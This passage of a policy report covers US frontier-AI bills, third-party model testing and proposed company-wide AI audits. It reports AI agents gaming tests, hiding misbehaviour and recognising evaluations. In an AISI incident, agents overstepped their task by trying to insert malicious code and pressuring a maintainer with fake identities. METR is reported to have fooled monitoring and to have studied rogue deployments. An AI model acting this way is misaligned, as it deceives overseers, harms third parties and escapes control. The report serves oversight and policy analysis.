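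The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan outlined a stronger version that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. It would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

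### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the section appears to cover existing laws too, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas.

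Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised the proposal in December for overriding state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The three-year limit comes from the June draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Section 9 of the July bill has no end date, so Fiefia's objection applies even more strongly to it.

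On paper, residents of the three states would lose little at first, because the bill matches or exceeds most of what their laws require. They would lose more later if a new danger appeared and Congress was slow to respond. In support of a single standard, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association made the reasonable point at the same event that states could define AI products differently and that conflicting rules burden small firms most. That problem is less serious for frontier laws, which exempt nearly all small firms and so far resemble one another.

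Trahan's rewrite would replace the ban with a minimum standard, or "floor". State laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 24 hours is stricter than 72. It is harder to compare a state law that requires frequent but shallow audits with a federal law that requires rarer, more thorough ones.

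Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cutting some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Although an executive order can't repeal state laws, political pressure can stop them from passing. Utah legislator Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*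 (2026)).

### Government review and Anthropic's leaked draft

The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model without permission unless the government intervened. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. A company that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

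Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to have a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. The government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. The tests would give officials direct evidence of what a model can do, so they wouldn't have to rely on a company or an auditor it pays. But the government would need enough skilled testers to keep up with every developer, and Congress could base its votes on which companies it favours rather than on safety.

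Anthropic's proposal would give the government much less power. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes its terms. Developers would publish safety frameworks and reports, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess them periodically. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, even if it found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or over $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could stop the model independently, and the draft would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

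Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That would conflict with the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in June for the government to have the power to block releases.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calls Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He prefers the draft's provisions on auditors' access to information. He also says one argument for the weaker powers is that a president who dislikes an AI company could abuse stronger ones. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from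 Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

Requiring a judge's approval is a fair safeguard against that kind of abuse, provided the court can act within hours. But that safeguard doesn't explain why Anthropic's draft bill would also remove the states' power to set their own disclosure and audit rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and that the company would revise the part on state law. He said states should keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators, in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

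### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised to maintain internal controls over their AI, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The Associated Press reported that Trump said he would name someone to supervise the agreement.

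These promises resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, but the accord has no legal force. Congress did not pass it, no regulator can demand evidence that a company is complying, and a signatory that withdraws faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The person he appoints could criticise a company in public but would have no power under the accord to see its records or order an audit.

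Other laws may make the promises partly enforceable. A company that falsely claims to have an independent auditor could be sued for deceiving the public, which is one of California's allegations against OpenAI. If a large developer included the accord's promises in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California could also sue it for breaking them.

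## What can outside testing of a model show?

Europe's code of practice and the FRONTIER Act both rely partly on outsiders who can judge a model for themselves, most directly by testing it. A test can show convincingly that a model is able to do something dangerous. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of what users will ask it to do.

### From agreement to publication

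The tester and the developer first agree on what the test is for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds of claim: that a model can do something, that its safeguards would withstand a determined attack, and that one model outperforms another. A test of ability should give the model all reasonable help, while a comparison must give every model the same tools and budget. The tester and the developer also agree on dates. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

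The developer then gives the tester access to a version of the model, usually through the company's own servers. The choice of version can decide the result. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its filters for biological content and supplied both the version it expected to launch and a "railfree" version without trained refusals. One task asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA. The railfree version usually succeeded against one such tool, using a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice. This indicates what someone might get from the model after defeating its safeguards. The launch version refused to try, which indicates how it treats an ordinary customer who makes the same request.

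Testers write tasks that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with the model's scores on the rest. A large gap would suggest that the other questions had leaked. SecureBio's tasks range from specialist examination questions to long jobs such as rebuilding a published biology tool from the paper that describes it.

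Drawing out a model's best performance (elicitation) takes skill and money. A model needs a "harness", the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's playbook cites a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising when the budget ran out, so a poor score can simply mean that the tester stopped too soon.

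Software does much of the scoring, but people have to check how the model got its answers. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Finally, the developer reviews the tester's draft, mainly to remove confidential information and correct errors. The developer usually summarises the findings in the system card, and the tester may publish a fuller report. SecureBio lets developers request the removal of business secrets but not of unfavourable results.

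### Who tests what

Governments, nonprofits and private firms all test frontier models, and most of them specialise:

| Tester | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK government) | Hacking, and safeguards against biological misuse |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US government), renamed in 2026 | Hacking, chemistry, biology, and the security of AI agents |
| METR | How long and difficult a task a model can complete unaided |
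| Apollo Research | Deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance |
| SecureBio | Knowledge and laboratory planning that could help someone misuse biology |
| Irregular | Hacking |

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

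The centre also worked with the company Scale AI on a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Models answered most of the questions that they identified as possibly dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

AISI has tested many models before release, but it has no legal power to demand access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. The request concerned models that both companies launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI regained access after 17 days, longer than the notice many testers get for an entire evaluation.

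The American arrangements are also voluntary, and the public knows less about them. The White House completed a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

### What each level of access can support

A tester who can only send a model requests and read its replies has "black-box" access. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers needed more than this, including the model's weights and information about how the company had built it. At the time, most outside testers had little more than black-box access.

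| Access | What it lets the tester do | Claims it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Set tasks and read the replies | The model can do a certain thing, or a certain safeguard can fail | Whether the model has abilities that the tester failed to draw out |
| Written reasoning | Read the notes the model writes as it works | The model cheated, planned to deceive or suspected a test | Whether the notes are complete and honest |
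| Internal weights | Retrain a copy and study the activity inside it | Safety training is easy or hard to strip out; hidden abilities are less likely | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Training information | Examine the data, the rewards and earlier versions | The test questions leaked, or training rewarded the model for hiding faults | How the finished model will act in new situations |

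These levels don't form a strict ladder. A company could show a tester its training records without handing over the weights.

Outside testers' access has improved considerably since 2024, at least at OpenAI. METR and Apollo Research have been able to read its models' written reasoning since GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also lists access to early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and some of the company's own test results. While testing OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, AISI received prototypes of the safeguards and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It reported more than a dozen weaknesses. By the end of the testing, finding a general way around the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

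A model's written reasoning is most useful to testers if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent. A company that penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat may get a model that cheats without writing the plan down. METR welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training its models this way, but a tester needs information about the training, or the company's word, to know whether a developer follows that practice.

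Developers of closed models still rarely let outsiders work directly with the weights. OpenAI, which published the weights of gpt-oss, retrained the model in-house to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside experts reviewed the methods and results and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. The review let them judge whether the experiment was sensible, though they did not run it themselves.

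The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, wants testers to have only the minimum information they need, and wants weights and training data protected. That caution is reasonable, since a thief could steal the weights from a poorly secured tester. But it is hard to decide in advance what testers need when their purpose is to find something the developer has missed.

Testers, like developers, have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust a test if the tester lacks privacy. A developer that sees the test questions on its servers could train its next model to answer them. OpenAI offers not to keep records of testers' requests when the work requires it.

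### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 tasks and it handles every one safely. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.) For a product that people use ten million times a day, the rule gives these limits:

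| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true failure rate could be far below the limit, or even zero. But a tester with 300 clean results can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails tens of thousands of times a day. That uncertainty hardly matters if the failure is a spelling mistake, but even one failure could be too many if it meant helping someone make a weapon.

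Real trials also give weaker evidence than the formula assumes because they are not independent. Testers often run the same scenario several times or change only a few words, so a model that passes once will probably pass again. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 trials provide as much evidence as about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 5.5%, or 550,000 failures a day.

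No correction can fix a test that leaves out the situations in which the model fails. The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble real use, and nobody can draw a random sample of the requests people will make next year. Attackers are a particular problem because they keep rewording a request until something works. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

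### Three measurements of one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on scoring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task that it would complete half the time.

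The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use for scoring. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
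|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting every case of cheating as a failure could understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these cases as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

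METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, mainly because of the long-term trend in AI and because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well have been right, but it relied partly on the developer's own evidence, which an outside test is supposed to check. METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

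The test revealed more about the model's conduct. METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI shared internal incidents in which the model had hidden its misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI was catching and reporting such obvious faults, it would probably catch more dangerous ones too. A few weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack to its own agents. METR had correctly identified the habit of gaming tests, but its evaluation could not show how far agents would go to game them.

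### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which an AI agent tries to complete a hacking task such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models over 122 runs. The agents worked inside isolated virtual machines, but AISI gave them access to the internet, as a human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do at their best.

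In ten of the runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

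| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that Mythos 5 misbehaves 21% of the time. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. Nine runs are therefore not nine independent failures. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence as well, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. Even if those runs were independent, nine without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

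AISI's choices contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the permitted area. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or to leave the wider internet alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that the people were real.

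The runs do establish that this behaviour is possible without anyone asking for it. A test of ability can also prove that something is possible. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's staff spent five months building the test, and the models beat it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

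Even this result has limits. The simulated company had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a misconfigured router made the attack easier (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*). That answers the concern about what ordinary customers can do with the model, but it is less reassuring about people who get around the safeguards or what an agent might do inside OpenAI.

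### When a model recognises the test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, the tester learns how it behaves when it believes it is being observed. It might hide a dangerous skill or behave unusually well, and 300 trials without a failure would then put no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use. In one of Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognized the test in 52% of samples, according to OpenAI's playbook. The model still answered correctly, so recognizing the test doesn't seem to have lowered its scores.

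OpenAI proposes fuller reporting to address problems like these. It wants testers to state the exact claim, the harness and the budget, and to always read samples of the model's work for signs of cheating, leaked questions or deliberate failure. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, the report should call the score a lower bound. These good practices would help readers spot a weak test, but they would not show how a model behaves when it detects no sign of being observed.

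METR argues that a conventional test before release can't settle that question either. If future models misbehave less, training may have made them better or taught them to avoid detection. Telling these apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which is part of the case for embedded evaluators. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more optimistic about what testers already know. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models cheat to complete the task in front of them, not to pursue a long-term goal.

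After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and reviewed how it designs tests. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its work (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). An agent with restricted internet access is safer to test but less like a real attacker.

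American agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Daniel Kokotajlo thinks voluntary arrangements are the underlying problem. He told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to testers, and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

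### Testing without an invitation

Independent researchers can also test a released model without the developer's agreement. They choose their own questions, take as long as they like and publish without approval. But they can test only the public product, and the company can close their accounts, much as Facebook did to the New York University researchers in 2021. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was showing that the generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

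The legal risk is harder to judge. Many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do. In the United States, a company might sue for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute security research done in good faith, but that policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it's unclear whether it covers someone testing a chatbot for racial bias. Copyright law also restricts bypassing digital locks. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions, declined to create one for this kind of research on generative AI.

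Few if any researchers have faced such a lawsuit, but the possibility can still discourage those without a university's lawyers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on reporting their findings. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts from suspension. An independent body, such as a university, could decide who qualifies, to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

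Companies have a fair objection to the technical part, because a researcher and a criminal may send identical requests for instructions to make a weapon. Screening applicants in advance would help, but it would bring back some of the delay and gatekeeping that uninvited testing avoids. A developer's promise also can't bind prosecutors or excuse harm to anyone else, so it would not have covered an agent that attacked a stranger's software project during a test.

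## How would an audit of a whole AI company work?

Even a tester with unlimited time and full access to a released model would learn little about the rest of the company that built it. The company might be using a more capable model internally, keeping its weights on a poorly protected server or routinely overruling its safety staff. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. They describe four ways to make this mistake:

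- A tester may examine the wrong model. Developers have many versions at once, including unfinished ones, custom versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
- The settings may change after the test. A new tool or a looser filter can make the same model more dangerous.
- Safe parts may add up to an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help someone who splits the job between several chats.
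- The public product may be much better protected than the weights. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as well as its models. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, published the proposal in January 2026 as he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026)). Several of his co-authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical difficulties well but also have a stake in the idea.

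### What the auditors would examine

An audit of a whole AI company both verifies the company's claims and evaluates its practices. A company that truthfully reports weak safeguards would pass the verification but fail the evaluation.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, including an AI system that escapes human control;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of weights or customers' data;
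- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every case that involved a frontier system and caused serious harm. They deliberately left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand more work to AI. These audits would therefore not supply the information that Chakravorti found missing from Anthropic's stock-market filing.

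Auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how staff respond to problems. They would include hardware because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than the model they produce.

An audit's public summary would include a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse if those conditions changed. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, return after a major release or accident, and use software to watch for changes in settings.

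### The four AI Assurance Levels

Years of access can support stronger conclusions than a few weeks of testing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit report know how much confidence it justifies.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main evidence | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1**, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; written reasoning; some internal documents | The auditor's own tests, a few interviews and the company's signed statements | The system has no glaring problems, if the company told the truth |
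| **AAL-2**, moderate | At least several months | A partial view inside important models; samples of training logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use | Repeats of the company's tests; interviews across departments; checks that the tested model is the one in use | The company did what it said in the areas the auditor sampled |
| **AAL-3**, high | Several years | All models, weights and training data; any decision or process; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring and a full account of major computing use | The finding is very likely true of the whole company, barring sophisticated deception |
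| **AAL-4**, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams, physical checks of chips and rewards for whistleblowers | The finding holds even if the company tries hard to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. One possible definition of this group is any company that has, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They do not say who should meet the top two levels, though they suggest AAL-4 could one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

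The best outside assessments had reached AAL-1 when the proposal came out, and most testers had far less access than that. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain and said the levels would be ready then only if companies and governments soon invested heavily in the technology.

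One of their examples of AAL-1 is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Conclusions at AAL-1 can go out of date within weeks. METR reviewed the version dated 11 February and then had to write a second review, because Anthropic sent it a revised report on 3 March.

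### Checking one claim at each level

Suppose a company says that no internal model has crossed its danger threshold. Before testing anything, an auditor would have to settle whether "model" includes unfinished versions, and whether the claim covers models that cross the threshold only when they have certain tools. The company also chose the threshold, so even a true claim wouldn't show that the threshold is sensible.

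At AAL-1, the company would give the auditor what it describes as its most capable model and sign a statement that it has nothing stronger. The auditor would test that model for dangerous skills with its safeguards switched off. A good result would support the claim for that model, but the auditor would have to rely on the company's statement about its other models.

An AAL-2 auditor would ask for a list of internal models, records of how the company divided its computing power, and samples of its training logs. The auditor would then repeat some of the company's tests, check whether models were deliberately underperforming, and ask staff whether anyone had left a model off the list.

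Testing a random sample of versions would be a good way to find widespread carelessness but a poor way to find one hidden model. If the company had 400 versions and the auditor tested 40 at random, the chance of picking one particular dangerous version would be 10%. If 40 of the 400 were dangerous, the chance of picking at least one would be about 99%. Both figures assume that the auditor's list of versions is complete.

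At AAL-3, auditors would try to verify that the list is complete by accounting for the company's chips. A company might have 200,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. If auditors traced 99% of the chips' working time over 90 days to known projects, the other 1% could have supplied about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ that American state laws use to define a frontier model. The company therefore could not have secretly trained a new model of that size on those chips in that period.

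The company could still have trained an existing model further in a dangerous skill, which takes far less computing power. AAL-3 auditors would therefore also need software that detects changes in behaviour and access to every model's weights.

AAL-4 auditors would want the hardware itself to produce evidence of what it had run, because they would not trust the company's records of its own chips. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. Other specialists would try to defeat these checks before anyone relied on them. Even a reader who thoroughly distrusted the company could then believe that it had tested every model. But a test can miss a skill that a model is hiding, or one that appears only with a better harness, so the reader could not be sure that every model was below the threshold.

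### When a company deceives its auditor

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Betts recounts in *The Machine That Knew When It Was Watched* that the company concealed the problem for nearly a decade. In 2015, senior staff approved telling California's regulators a story that left out the software.

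Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They needed no confidential documents or help from Volkswagen, because anyone could buy or rent one of the cars and drive it normally.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* applies the legal term for Volkswagen's software, "defeat device", to AI. A defeat device detects a test and secretly changes how the system behaves, so the results don't reflect ordinary use. A company could build one deliberately, for example by giving auditors a safer version of a model than the one it uses. A model could also learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Auditors could investigate a deceptive model with an honest company's help, but a dishonest company would control much of the evidence they depend on.

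If the product is public, auditors can open ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers they get with those of the model the company supplied for the audit. Researchers are developing "fingerprints", statistical patterns in a model's answers that could reveal whether the company had supplied a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that the limits of this technique are poorly understood, and that there has been little research on whether it can detect changes to a system's filters or hidden instructions.

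Auditors can't use a customer account to test a model that exists only inside the company. They could instead inspect randomly chosen logs, compare private documents with public statements, and give employees a protected way to report omissions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying employees who reveal hidden computing power. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count this against it, as financial auditors do.

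Auditors also have to keep their test questions secret from the company. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try out software that hides the tester's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the tester. So far it has worked only on small systems that nobody uses commercially.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. The lower two audit levels offer no assurance of catching it either. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor checks more of them but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. A company that cheated as Volkswagen did could pass an AAL-1 audit and perhaps an AAL-2 audit.

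### METR's trial with four companies

The nonprofit METR announced in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that it would assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity", not for a single model. It published the result, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May. The report is still the closest thing to a trial of a company-wide audit across the industry.

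Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which of the non-public facts it could publish. It then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week in advance. They could suggest corrections but had no right to approve or block it.

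METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents had the means and motive to do this, and an opportunity to get past the safeguards. Its evidence included six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' answers to its questions.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes, much as it can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that the monitoring would be very hard for current models to beat.

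METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents facing difficult tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything extreme to gain long-term power.

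The attack on Hugging Face two months later fits this description fairly well, since the apparent aim of OpenAI's agents was to trick a scoring system. It is an imperfect test of METR's forecast, because OpenAI had started those agents itself.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public being told, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered those facts highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant.

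The pilot doesn't fit neatly into any of the four levels. It covered each company's internal use of AI, which an AAL-1 audit mostly ignores. But it assessed only one month and one kind of risk. It also relied on the companies' word for some important points, such as whether they had trained their models to make their reasoning look readable. AAL-2 requires more direct evidence.

METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic now have deeper access. Brundage and colleagues describe embedded auditors as a simple way to provide the continuous monitoring AAL-3 requires, and American regulators already place staff inside large banks and nuclear plants. But AAL-3 also requires several auditors with the authority to examine anything, and Anthropic does not let METR examine its model's architecture.

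### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

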